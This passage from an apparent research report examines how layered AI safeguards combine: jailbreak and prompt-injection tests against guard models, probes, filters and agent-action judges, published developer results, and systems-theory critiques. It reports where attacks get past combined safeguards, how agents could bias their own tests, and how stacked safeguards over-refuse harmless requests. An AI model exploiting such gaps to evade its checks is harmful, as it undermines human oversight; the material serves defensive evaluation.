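The workshop that Jackson and colleagues reported on in September 2026 found weaknesses common to most of these models. Most assume that their parameters are independent, which Jackson and colleagues argue is rarely justified. For example, an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection. Modelling such links soon takes a lot of work, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. Each link also needs its own figure, which may be too uncertain to improve the estimate.

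The models are also static, although attackers and defenders react to each other. If a developer bans more accounts, criminals may open new ones, which creates more alerts and slows down the bans. A standard Bayesian network cannot contain such a loop, because its arrows cannot lead back to where they started. Analysts can give each week its own set of variables, or simulate the attackers and defenders individually, but both approaches need many more estimates. Or they can keep a simple model and update it whenever something important happens, such as the release of a much more capable AI.

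The hardest problem is checking whether a model is right. Insurers can compare a flood model with flood records, but the AI catastrophes that these models describe have not happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. Analysts can still check some parts of a model. For instance, they could run an experiment to measure how much an AI helps novice hackers and compare the result with the model's estimate. They can also vary each input to see how much it affects the answer, but this doesn't show whether the answer is right.

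The workshop's reply was to build several simple models with different assumptions and compare them. Two models may give different estimates of the yearly damage but both show that one measure would help more than another, and that may be all a company needs to know to choose between the measures. The paper also suggests averaging the models' results, as weather forecasters do. But forecasters can give more weight to models that have predicted well in the past, and AI risk models have no comparable record, so comparing rankings seems more useful for now.

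Suppose that, in the earlier network with a common cause, nobody knows how often the evaluation misses a dangerous capability, and estimates run from 5 to 40 per cent. The chance that all three measures fail then lies between 2.7 and 20.5 per cent. Across that range, halving the evaluation's miss rate reduces the risk more than adding a fourth measure of the same kind. The ranking reverses only if each measure fails less than about half the time when the evaluation has missed a dangerous capability, so the developer should try hardest to measure that failure rate.

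Agreement between models means less if they all share the same mistake. Models that assume independence multiply the overall failure rates, so they give a risk of 0.3 per cent with the fourth measure and 0.5 per cent with the common cause halved. Ten such models would all wrongly rank the fourth measure as better. At least one model in any comparison should therefore include a common cause, even if the probability of that cause is little more than a guess.

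## Testing the assembled set of safeguards

A developer that can run its safeguards together can attack the whole set and count the attacks that get through, instead of inferring the combined effect from separate figures or expert estimates. This works for refusal training, filters and automated monitoring, but not for audits or reporting duties. Two studies from 2026 show how far the count can differ from a prediction, and some developers now publish results for their own layered safeguards.

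### Three questions that need different tests

People who test safeguards separately usually end up using different attacks on each, because a good tester adapts to whatever is in the way. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore distinguish three questions, each with its own test:

| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Can attackers get the same harmful tasks done past each safeguard? | Attack each safeguard separately, with attacks adapted to it |
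| Do the safeguards fail on the same input? | Give all the safeguards identical inputs |
| What gets past the assembled set? | Attack the whole set as users would meet it |

Suppose a company tests a filter and refusal training on 100 harmful tasks. For every task, its testers find one wording that gets past the filter and a different one that gets past the refusal training. If the company counts the tasks on which each safeguard failed, the pair looks useless, because each failed on all 100. But if each safeguard stops every wording that beat the other, then no wording in the test beats both, and by that count the pair looks perfect. Neither result shows whether testers could find wordings that beat both safeguards at once, which is what a real attacker would look for.

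The correlation formula needs identical inputs, so a developer cannot fill it in with results from separately adapted attacks.

### Seven safeguards around two older models

Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around two open language models from 2023, Vicuna and Llama 2, each with 7 billion parameters:

- a guard model, which is a separate AI that classifies requests and answers as safe or unsafe
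- a filter that blocks improbable text
- a check for unusual strings of characters
- two probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal activity, one at an early stage of processing and one in the middle
- an added instruction that encourages the model to refuse
- a voting method, which runs several slightly altered copies of a request and follows the majority of the responses

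An automated attacker adapted to each safeguard in turn and attempted 100 harmful tasks, in three separate runs. On Vicuna, it succeeded in 74 per cent of attempts with no safeguard, 65 per cent with the voting method and 3 per cent with the guard model. With each of the other five safeguards, the rate was between 72 and 75 per cent, too close to 74 to show any benefit.

The researchers then checked whether the safeguards failed on the same tasks. The correlations don't show that any two safeguards share a weakness, because the attacks' results were about as correlated when no safeguard was present. The 15 pairs that leave out the guard model had correlations from 0.49 to 0.65. Three runs without safeguards had correlations with each other from 0.56 to 0.66, with an average of 0.62. Only five of the 15 pairs exceeded that average, by 0.026 at most.

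Most of the agreement came from the tasks. Some harmful tasks were easy to get Vicuna to do and others were hard, so attacks tended to succeed on the same ones whichever safeguard was in place. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often attacks succeeded on each task with no safeguard, the average correlation for these pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171. Eckhardt and Lee described the same effect in computer programs. Because of this effect, a developer can make almost any two safeguards look alike by choosing a test set full of very easy and very hard tasks.

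On Llama 2, which refuses more readily, adjusting for difficulty removed only 34 per cent of the correlation. The share therefore varies by model, so developers cannot assume that a figure measured on one model holds for another.

### What identical inputs revealed

For the question about inputs, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the final 800 attack prompts from one run and gave all of them to every safeguard. The guard model blocked 786, while the text filter and the early probe blocked none. Because the filter and the probe both passed on Vicuna's own answers, they had a correlation of exactly 1 with each other and with no safeguard at all. Their correlation therefore doesn't show that they have identical weaknesses.

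A high block rate can be just as misleading. On Llama 2, the middle probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts, but this barely reduced the number of successful attacks because nearly all the blocked prompts would have failed anyway. A developer who reported that the probe "stops 64 per cent of attacks" would mostly be counting prompts that Llama 2 would have refused without it. Also running the same inputs without safeguards exposes both mistakes.

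### The whole set against its parts

Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted how well the assembled set would do by counting the tasks on which the attacker had beaten every safeguard separately. They then attacked the assembled set directly.

| Set | Best single safeguard | Predicted from separate tests | Assembled set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, all seven | 3.0% | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| Vicuna, six without the guard model | 64.7% | 47.3% | 57.3% |
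| Llama 2, six without the guard model | 5.3% | 1.3% | 6.3% |

With the guard model included, so few attacks succeeded that the three figures on Vicuna are too close to tell apart. The six-layer sets are more informative. On Vicuna, the attacker succeeded in 57.3 per cent of attempts instead of the predicted 47.3 per cent, so the six safeguards were only about 7 percentage points better than the voting method alone. On Llama 2, they were no better than the best single safeguard. Multiplying the six separate success rates on Vicuna would have given about 14 per cent, which is much further from the actual rate than the 47.3 per cent predicted.

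They also assembled four pairs on Vicuna. The predicted rates ranged from 59 to 67 per cent and the measured rates from 66 to 76 per cent. No pair did better than its stronger member.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gaps to interactions between safeguards, but their own control suggests a simpler cause for at least some of them, which is that an automated attacker sometimes fails on a task by chance. Two runs without safeguards each succeeded in about 74 per cent of attempts, with a correlation of 0.62, so both would succeed on only about 67 per cent of tasks. The same prediction method would therefore give 67 per cent even with no safeguards in place, which is close to the predictions for the real pairs. With six separate runs, chance failures would lower the prediction further.

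Whichever explanation is right, a prediction based on attacking each safeguard separately made the assembled set look safer than it was. A real attacker has to succeed only once against the whole set.

Tested one at a time, the seven safeguards refused 60 of 100 harmless requests between them. The assembled set refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself. Luck cannot explain these extra refusals, because nobody searched for harmless requests that would be refused. The added instruction and the voting method both change how Vicuna produces its answer, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone. On a separate sample of 400 harmless requests, the assembled set refused 398.

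This is a very poor trade-off. Five of the seven safeguards gave no detectable protection against the main attack, but all of them could contribute to the refusals. People would not use a product that refused 83 per cent of harmless requests.

### How far the results apply

The ranking of safeguards depended heavily on the attack method. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tried a second automated method that used about a thirtieth of the search effort, the attack success rate rose from 3 to 19 per cent against the guard model and fell against each of the other safeguards. A developer who had used only the original method would have greatly overestimated the best safeguard in the set.

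Both models are small and old, and current products have better-trained models and stronger classifiers. The study also covers only single exchanges, but many attackers spread a request over a long conversation. The 57 and 83 per cent figures are therefore weak evidence about any product now on sale. The controls apply more widely, because luck and task difficulty affect tests of any model.

Grading the answers was another source of error. A human reader agreed with the AI grader on 63 (79 per cent) of 80 answers that the AI had graded consistently. Mistakes on that scale can't explain the difference between 3 and 74 per cent, but they could affect differences of a few percentage points.

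The method also becomes less informative as safeguards improve. With no safeguard, attacks on Llama 2 succeeded on only about 15 of 100 tasks, and the correlations between runs varied from 0.17 to 0.50. The full seven-layer set let through none of 300 attempts. Even if those attempts were independent, the true failure rate could still be about 1 per cent, and the result does not show which safeguards fail together.

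### Checking what AI agents do

AI agents can do damage without producing any dangerous text, for instance by deleting a company's database. Developers therefore check each action before the agent carries it out. Yang tested such checks on 1,119 labeled actions. The correct response was to block 560 of them, allow 379 and give a warning for 180. Yang left the warning cases out of the error rates.

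One check was a set of 174 rules that look for suspicious patterns in the text of an action. The other four were "judges", general-purpose language models that read the action and decide what to do with it. All five faced the same actions, so their joint failures can be counted directly:

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Predicted by multiplying | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |
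| The rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |

The second judge caught only about half of what the first had missed, while the rules caught nearly 90% of what a judge had missed. On Yang's index, where 2 means that two layers fail independently, pairs that combined rules with a judge scored between 1.8 and 2.1.

Using judges from different companies hardly helped. A judge from the Chinese developer DeepSeek shared about as many errors with other companies' judges as judges from a single company shared with each other. Yang could not establish why. Some actions may be hard for any language model to judge, but Yang's estimates of the share of excess joint failures that this difficulty explains ranged from 32 to 62 per cent, depending on the method.

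A separate experiment shows why a check's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to its value in a combined set. Yang added a pack of cloud-computing rules to the rule set, which cut the rule set's own miss rate by a fifth, from 13.9 to 11.1 per cent. The pack added nothing to any set that already contained three judges. Nearly all the extra actions it blocked were ones that all four judges had already caught. By contrast, a crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86 per cent of dangerous actions but caught a few that three judges had let through.

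A serious limitation of these results is that the actions were fixed test cases, so no adversary adapted to the checks. An attacker who knew the rules could write actions that matched none of them, then look for one that also fooled the judge. The checks' near-independence on a fixed list gives no assurance against an attacker who searches for cases that both miss.

The evidence for independence is also limited. With only 7 joint misses, the true joint miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 2.6 per cent. The pairs did not pass the formal test of independence that Yang had set in advance, so it is safer to conclude only that the study detected no dependence. All the actions came from the project that wrote the rules, and its team had added rules after seeing some of the actions. Most of the scripts in a set from another team got past every check, and on that set the rules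 and judges were only about halfway between complete dependence and independence.

A check isn't useful just because it is independent. The original rules missed 53 per cent of the cloud service and database actions they should have blocked.

### What developers have published

Developers' results are valuable because they come from testing products that people use, with testers who often adapt to the safeguards. But each company chooses its own tests and decides what to publish.

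Meta's results come closest to the full comparison of two measures, which tests neither, each alone, and both. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes a guardrail system that Meta uses for its own AI agents. One part detects attempts to override the agent's instructions, and another checks the agent's reasoning for signs of hijacking. Learnopoly's *META AI OPEN-SOURCE LLAMAFIREWALL* gives Meta's figures for a standard test of hijacking attacks. The attacks succeeded 17.6 per cent of the time with neither guardrail, 7.5 per cent with the detector, 2.9 per cent with the reasoning check and 1.75 per cent with both.

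Multiplying the fractions of successes that each guardrail leaves gives 1.2 per cent, which is lower than the measured rate, so the two overlap somewhat. The detector removes 10.1 percentage points alone but only about 1.2 when the reasoning check is already running. It may still be worth adding, since it cuts the remaining successes by 40 per cent.

Anthropic has published success rates for similar attacks with and without its safeguards. According to VentureBeat, attempts to hijack Claude Opus 4.8 in a web browser succeeded 31.5 per cent of the time without safeguards and 0.5 per cent with them. The safeguards reduced success much less in a test of the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). In that test, the model operated a computer through its screen, and attackers could try repeatedly. By the 200th attempt, they had succeeded in 78.6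 per cent of cases without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

The models and tasks differ, so these results don't show how much of the contrast comes from repetition. But repetition clearly matters, since a single attempt in the screen test succeeded only 17.8 per cent of the time without safeguards. Task difficulty also affected the results, because 200 independent attempts at that rate would almost certainly have succeeded in every case.

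A safeguard can also become less valuable when the underlying model improves. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Once a model resists every attack in a test, that test can no longer measure what another safeguard adds. A harder test still could, since attackers succeeded 2 per cent of the time within 15 attempts on an outside benchmark.

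The most detailed evidence on layered filters comes from Cunningham, Wei and colleagues' *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), an Anthropic study of classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared a probe that reads the protected model's internal activity with a classifier that is a separate language model. The probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than two such classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, although a second classifier takes far more computation to run than the probe. They set every combination to refuse the same share of ordinary conversations, so the better results did not come from blocking more.

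Human red teams then attacked four complete systems. The table counts "high-risk" weaknesses, meaning attacks that got useful answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Weaknesses found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
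| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| A probe that passes suspicious cases to a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last system had the lowest rate of discovered weaknesses and needed 3.5 per cent of the computing power of the first. But its lower rate than the two middle systems is weak evidence that it resists attack better. At the single classifier's rate, 198,000 attempts would have found 1.8 weaknesses on average, so finding one is not surprising. The systems also protected different models, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests.

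A red team's failure to find an attack is weak evidence, too, that none exists. No participant in the official programme found a "universal" attack on the third system that drew detailed answers to all eight questions, but experts working outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

Two layers do not always give two chances to stop an attack. In the last system, the classifier sees only the conversations that the probe flags, about 5.5 per cent of traffic, so an attack that the probe rates as harmless gets through however good the classifier is. In return, the probe can flag many more conversations, because flagged conversations go to the classifier instead of being refused immediately.

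OpenAI makes the strongest claim about a whole set of safeguards in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which calls the set "more than the sum of its parts". The set includes safety training, classifiers that can interrupt an answer, and automated searches for patterns across conversations. Supporting the claim requires testing both the parts and the whole set on the same attacks. The card's main test of resistance to misuse covers the model without the full set of production safeguards, and OpenAI says that the test measures one layer. The card also reports an early result for biological misuse, in which the safeguards caught 93.5 per cent of key prompts from testers attempting six new tasks.

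A later announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), reports that its new model refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a test of cyber misuse, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests not refused fell from 41 to 8.5 per cent. This is a large improvement in one layer, but Yang's rule pack shows why the full set of safeguards may not improve as much. If the classifiers already caught most of the requests that only the new model refuses, the residual risk has fallen much less.

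### Running a whole-set test

Suppose the company with the coding agent wants to test its refusal training, filter and automated monitoring. It first tests all three safeguards together, then removes one at a time. For the configuration without refusal training, it uses an earlier version of the model. Every configuration receives the same 1,000 past attacks and 10,000 harmless requests. A red team also gets the same number of hours to develop 1,000 new attacks against each configuration.

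| Configuration | Past attacks that succeed | New attacks that succeed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three safeguards | 20 | 50 | 80 |
| Without refusal training | 22 | 120 | 60 |
| Without the filter | 90 | 140 | 50 |
| Without monitoring | 50 | 60 | 45 |

A fixed collection of past attacks can understate how much a safeguard helps. Suppose the company built its collection by recording requests that the model had failed to refuse. Removing refusal training then lets through only 2 more of those attacks, because they were selected for getting past it, even though it stops 70 new attacks. A fixed collection should therefore include attacks adapted to each safeguard, as Alotaibi and Ahmed's 800 prompts did, and should add attacks adapted to the whole set.

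Monitoring looks better on past attacks than on new ones. It stops only 10 new attacks and blocks 35 harmless requests. The company might improve it or replace it with something that works differently. Before dropping it, the company should check whether it backs up another safeguard that could fail. Tests that remove one safeguard at a time can miss a backup's value, because the other safeguard is still stopping the same attacks.

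Each configuration should otherwise keep the order and settings of the real product, because one safeguard may change what the next one receives. The company also needs a configuration with no safeguards, and should repeat it at least three times to see how much results vary by chance. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's first two runs on Llama 2, no pair of safeguards appeared to exceed the control, but the third run overturned that result.

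External testers can sometimes evaluate a model with one safeguard turned off. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes an assessment of the model's biological abilities for which OpenAI switched off its content filters. This kind of test shows what the filters have to block. To measure how well the filters block it, testers would have to repeat the dangerous tasks with the filters on.

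**Counting false alarms.** The harmless requests should include both ordinary traffic and requests that merely look dangerous, because a setting that suits one may not suit the other. Alotaibi and Ahmed set their middle probe to block about 1 per cent of general instructions, but it blocked 26 per cent of the harmless requests in their main test. Cunningham and colleagues measured refusals on real traffic with a "shadow deployment", which records what a system would have blocked without affecting users.

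**Scoring referrals to a human.** Some checks can refer a case to a person instead of allowing or blocking it. One of Yang's judges referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. It missed only 1.4 per cent of the actions if referrals count as successes, the best result of the four judges, but 9.8 per cent, an ordinary result, if they count as misses. Counting referrals as successes instead of misses reversed five of the study's conclusions, each time in favour of the judge that referred most often.

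The right scoring rule depends on whether someone will read the referral in time and decide correctly, and Yang had no data on this. A developer should fix the rule before seeing any results, because it may otherwise be tempted to pick the one that makes its product look safer. If it doesn't yet know how well its reviewers perform, it should report the results under both rules.

A company that rents a model from another developer may not get the version it asked for. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches of actions, but an older model answered 50 of them. In 36 of those 50, the version recorded with each response was the only sign of the change. The older model also answered far more often in some collections of actions than in others, so comparing collections would partly have meant comparing models.

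Such changes can have large effects. In Yang's main test, a newer version of another judge, Claude Sonnet, missed 95 of the 560 dangerous actions and raised 4 false alarms on the 379 harmless ones. An older version missed only 21 but raised 76 false alarms. The conditions of the two tests also differed, so the version may not explain the whole difference. Rules and judges remained close to independent in both tests even though the judges' error rates changed, so a developer who had recorded only the correlation would have missed the change.

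**Retesting after changes.** A new model, filter setting or rule can change both what gets through and how much the other safeguards add. OpenAI reproduces reported attacks on its models, tries to block them and then retests them. It also checked that Astra's safeguards still covered attacks from earlier test periods. This guards against known weaknesses returning, but an attacker will also look for weaknesses that a change has created, so a retest needs some new attacks as well as the old ones. It also needs the harmless requests, because the easiest way to stop an attack that got through is to make a filter block more of everything.

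## Where aggregation breaks down in complex settings

A developer can retest its own safeguards after every change because it controls the model, the filters and their settings. Nobody has that control over measures spread across competing companies, banks, schools and governments, or over the people who react to those measures. Some of the problems this causes have workable solutions, but others limit what a single figure for the combined effect can mean.

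### Partial adoption and displacement

Suppose four companies sell similar AI models, and each model helps 100 fraudsters a year. A new filter would stop 90 of the 100 at any company that installs it. Some of those 90 may give up, but others may move to a company without the filter and succeed there.

| Companies with the filter | Fraudsters who get help if nobody switches | If half of those stopped switch |
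|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 400 |
| 1 | 310 | 355 |
| 2 | 220 | 310 |
| 3 | 130 | 265 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 |

If half of the blocked fraudsters switch to a company without the filter, each of the first three companies to install it reduces the total by only 45, and the fourth reduces it by 225. After the third installation, three-quarters of the market has the filter, but it has delivered only three-eighths of its full benefit. Each of the three companies would still record 90 fraudsters stopped, so adding up their results would give twice the real reduction.

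The fourth model might be one that anyone can download and run without a filter. The last row is then unachievable, and reducing harm further depends on measures that work whichever model the fraudster used, such as a bank's checks on unusual payments. An evaluator should therefore count harm across the whole market and separately estimate the share of fraudsters who switch models. Police records of which models fraudsters used before and after the filter was introduced would give a rough figure for that share.

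### Harms that build slowly

Discrimination can grow in steps too small for any one audit to catch. A company might retrain its AI hiring tool every year on its latest hires, with each new version lowering women's share of hires by a twentieth. An auditor who compares each version with the previous one, and objects only to changes of more than a tenth, will pass every version. After ten years, women's share will have fallen from 50 to 30 per cent. Comparing each version with the first would have exposed the problem by the third year.

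Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, describe a similar loop for AI agents that write software. An agent reads the company's existing code before adding more, so over months the tests and documentation increasingly reflect its own judgement. Any bias the agent has can then enter the tests meant to reveal it. They inferred this from public documents and have not confirmed that it happens.

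Damage to democratic processes raises the further problem of delayed benefits. Suppose AI-written false stories lower the share of voters who trust election results by 1 percentage point a year. Labels on AI-generated content would prevent 0.4 points of that fall each year. School lessons on judging sources would have no effect for four years, until the first pupils can vote, and would then stop the fall completely. The labels would have prevented more of the fall after five years (2 points versus 1), but the lessons would have prevented more after ten (6 points versus 4).

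The evaluator should therefore choose several dates in advance and report the effect at each. Early effects will be hard to detect, since a survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points. Trust also responds to scandals and the economy, so it would help to start the lessons later in some regions and compare them with the rest. Testing whether pupils can recognise false stories would give an earlier but weaker sign, because pupils who learn to doubt false stories may also come to doubt true ones.

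### Several harms in one score

When a package of mitigations affects several harms, its effects can't be combined into a single measure until someone decides how much each harm matters. Suppose a regulator is choosing between two packages for banks that use AI. Package A uses strict automated fraud checks, which also wrongly turn away more loan applicants from minority groups. Package B combines milder checks with audits for discrimination. Without either package, there would be 20 large frauds and 10,000 unfair refusals a year.

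| | Package A | Package B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in large frauds | 12 fewer (60% better) | 6 fewer (30% better) |
| Change in unfair refusals | 1,000 more (10% worse) | 4,000 fewer (40% better) |
| Score if both harms count equally | 25 | **35** |
| Score if fraud counts for 75% | **42.5** | 32.5 |

The scores are weighted averages of the percentages, and changing the weights reverses the ranking of the packages. The scores also don't show that package A makes one of the harms worse, which the law might forbid no matter how much fraud the package prevents.

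The regulator can still use the calculation to see how much the result depends on the weights. Package A wins only if fraud counts for more than 62.5 per cent of the score. Choosing A over B means preventing 6 more large frauds and accepting 5,000 more unfair refusals. People can debate that choice openly, but if they see only a score of 42.5, they won't know the regulator has made it. If one package did better on both harms, it would win under any weights and the regulator wouldn't need a score.

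The same improvement can be beneficial in one use and harmful in another. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) points out that making a model less biased can also make it better at surveillance. A facial recognition system that works equally well on everyone is fairer to people at a passport gate, but it also helps a government follow members of a minority whom the system used to misidentify. Like the technical defences that reduce one risk and raise another, a reduction in bias needs a separate entry for each harm and each use.

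### How added protection can do harm

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts called for more guards at American nuclear plants. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the plants less secure. He described three mechanisms:

- **Common-mode errors.** An extra component can introduce a fault that disables all the others. A further engine protects an aircraft against losing power, but it is also one more engine that could catch fire and destroy the plane. Similarly, a new guard might secretly be working for the terrorists.
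- **Social shirking.** Guards who know that others are watching may watch less carefully themselves.
- **Overcompensation.** People who feel better protected may take greater risks.

Safeguards are software too, and they can break the systems they protect. Kroll and colleagues mention a case in which a badly formatted update to a popular security tool stopped computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets.

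Adding a second check can let more errors through if it makes the first reviewer less careful. Suppose a nurse reviews a medical chatbot's advice and catches 90 per cent of its dangerous errors. The hospital then adds an automatic checker that catches 60 per cent. The nurse comes to rely on it and catches only half of the errors it misses. The share of errors that reaches patients rises from 10 to 20 per cent (0.4 × 0.5), although multiplying the original failure rates predicts a fall to 4 per cent. The hospital could detect this by planting errors and measuring how many the nurse catches while the checker is running.

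Responsibility can also become spread across organisations. The chatbot's developer may count on the nurse to catch errors, while the hospital counts on the developer's filter. Kroll and colleagues argue that a "human in the loop" often takes the blame without real control. After an Uber self-driving car killed a woman pushing a bicycle in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, although the automated system had also failed to recognise her. An evaluator should therefore ask which organisation is responsible for each measure and whether the person named as a backup has the time and information to act.

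The cause of overcompensation is harder to identify. If new safeguards halve each user's chance of misusing a model, and the company then opens it to three times as many users, expected misuse rises by 50%. The safeguards caused that rise only if the company would not have expanded access without them.

These examples show that extra protection can backfire, but not that it usually does. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard University, made this point in a reply to Sagan, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004). He showed that the result depends on how strongly guards affect each other, for which no public data existed. The table gives the chance that a force of each size would stop an attack under each rule he compared. A single guard would succeed 75 per cent of the time in the first three rows and 10 per cent in the last.

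| Effect of each added guard on every guard's effectiveness | 2 guards | 4 guards | 6 guards | 10 guards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 15 percentage points (Sagan's assumption) | 84% | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Falls by 15% of its current level | 87% | 92% | 91% | 85% |
| Falls by 5% of its current level | 92% | 98% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Rises by 20% of its current level | 23% | 53% | 82% | Over 99% |

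The last rule is plausible because some guards said they would run from a hopeless fight, and might stay if there were more of them. A larger force can also require two people to be present for any critical task, which limits what one traitor can do. Bunn suggested using mock attacks to find out which rule is most accurate. AI developers could likewise vary the number of reviewers in red-team exercises.

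Ghaffarzadegan simulated all three of Sagan's mechanisms in *How a System Backfires*. Infiltration made security rise at first and then fall, because the plants kept hiring guards without increasing their capacity to vet and supervise them. Shirking wasted effort and made infiltration more damaging. Overcompensation did not cause a reversal by itself, though it left the plants more exposed to infiltrators. The simulation was not based on real data, so it can show which mechanisms can reverse the effect but not how often they do.

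In the online forum post *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, OscarD (2025) argued that adding components makes the whole system harder to understand and gives attackers more to exploit. Splitting a small budget can also leave every layer weak. For example, two engineers working together might build a filter that misses 5 per cent of attacks, while working separately they would build two that each miss 30 per cent. Even if the two filters failed independently, together they would miss 9 per cent.

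One commenter, Chris Leong, compared weak layers to a line of six children in front of a tank. Another, zeshen, objected that safety engineers add a second barrier because even a very good one can fail. They don't treat layering as a choice between many weak barriers and one strong one. OscarD replied that limited budgets force that choice anyway. Both points are sound, but they apply to different decisions. Zeshen gives a reason to back up a strong barrier, and the budget limits OscarD raises are a reason not to weaken that barrier to pay for the backup.

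OscarD would also rather have one strong, simple argument that a superintelligent AI is safe than many vague ones, but concedes that any such argument might have a flaw nobody has noticed. That possibility is a reason to keep some independent protection.

Removing a danger is often better than adding a layer of protection against it. If an AI agent doesn't need to delete a company's database, taking away its permission to do so is simpler and safer than monitoring every deletion. Kroll and colleagues, following Nancy Leveson, consider this kind of redesign the best option. They consider added controls useful when engineers derive them from an explicit model of the whole system.

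### The systems-theory objection

Leveson's advice rests on an account of accidents that challenges much of the arithmetic used to calculate combined effects. Her framework, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) applies STAMP to algorithm governance. A regulator sets rules for a company and receives its reports, managers set policies for engineers and see their test results, and engineers give an AI agent instructions and check its work. Accidents happen when an instruction is wrong, missing or late, or when feedback is misleading or never arrives. This can happen even when every component works as its designers specified.

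Timing is the clearest example. Suppose a monitor recognises 95 per cent of an agent's dangerous actions, and the engineer on duty always responds by stopping the agent. Combining these rates suggests that the two prevent 95 per cent of the harm, but that holds only if the engineer acts in time. If the decision takes 30 minutes and the damage takes 10, they prevent none. Both components still perform as rated, so an evaluator who looks only at their failure rates will miss this problem in how they work together.

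A component's rating may also stop applying when the component moves to a different system. Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem of its 737 MAX was safe because it had performed well in a military aircraft. According to Kroll and colleagues, the 737 MAX version had important differences that Boeing did not tell pilots about, and fatal crashes followed.

Making a model more reliable may not make a system safer. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) argues that discussions of AI safety confuse safety with the reliability of models. Kroll and colleagues cite a tool that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The tool measured a patient's need by the cost of their past care. Because Black patients spent less than white patients with equivalent conditions, it underestimated how ill they were. Making its cost predictions more accurate would not have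 corrected this.

The objection also applies to figures from testing a whole set of measures together, because the set changes over time. Carlucci and colleagues analysed a typical leading AI company that uses coding agents internally. They describe how exceptions to the rules could accumulate, unused alerts could disappear and reviewers could face more work in the same hours. Each adjustment may be reasonable, but all of them respond to the same pressure for speed and weaken control. A joint failure rate measured in January may therefore be wrong by June, even if nobody has made an obvious mistake.

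Supporters of this approach therefore look for unsafe instructions and missing feedback instead of calculating probabilities, which Leveson considers unknowable. Carlucci and colleagues found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies in the published safety frameworks and related rules. For example, the public documents name someone who can expand an AI system's use, but nobody with matching authority to reduce it.

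Some evidence suggests that STPA, Leveson's technique for finding hazards, finds real faults. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers spent five months applying it part-time. They found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a good result for the effort, but the judgement about prevention was made in hindsight, and the paper doesn't compare the result with what two engineers could have found by another method.

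### The answer from those who quantify

People who build risk models can accept nearly all of these examples and still defend using probabilities. The calculation failed in the case of the engineer's late response because it left out time, and a better model would include the chance that the engineer responds before the damage is done. If the damage took more than 30 minutes in 30 per cent of cases, the monitor and engineer would prevent 0.95 × 0.3, or about 29 per cent, of the harm. The examples therefore rule out multiplying component ratings, but not estimating how the components work together.

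*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) presents its method as covering interactions across a whole system as well as the behaviour of its parts. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) include STPA among the tools for identifying how harm could arise, before analysts estimate the likelihood of each path. The five industries they reviewed, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, all combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for other risks.

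The best argument for quantifying risks is that organisations have to choose which ones to address. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately don't rank the hazards they found, because they lack data on likelihood and severity. But a company that can fix only 5 of 50 problems still needs some estimate of which matter most.

However, better models can include only interactions that someone has thought of. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that traditional methods assume analysts can identify most ways of failing in advance, an assumption that suits AI poorly. The difficulty is greatest for loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably stop or reverse what AI systems do. Carlucci and colleagues note that loss of control has no agreed sequence of steps to model and no catastrophic precedents, and that tests of whether AI systems would behave in ways that lead to it are immature.

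The two approaches are less opposed in practice than in theory, and Sean Fillingham and Jakub Kryś worked on both papers. The most defensible procedure is to use a control analysis to find the dangerous interactions, estimate probabilities where there is evidence, and list the other hazards without a number. An incomplete total published with that list is better than one that counts the unquantified hazards as zero without disclosing it.

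### How climate researchers measured policy packages

Researchers in other fields have tried to measure the combined effect of policies after governments adopted them. The most ambitious recent attempt is *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions* (Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues, *Science*, 2024), which examined about 1,500 policies in 41 countries from 1998 to 2022.

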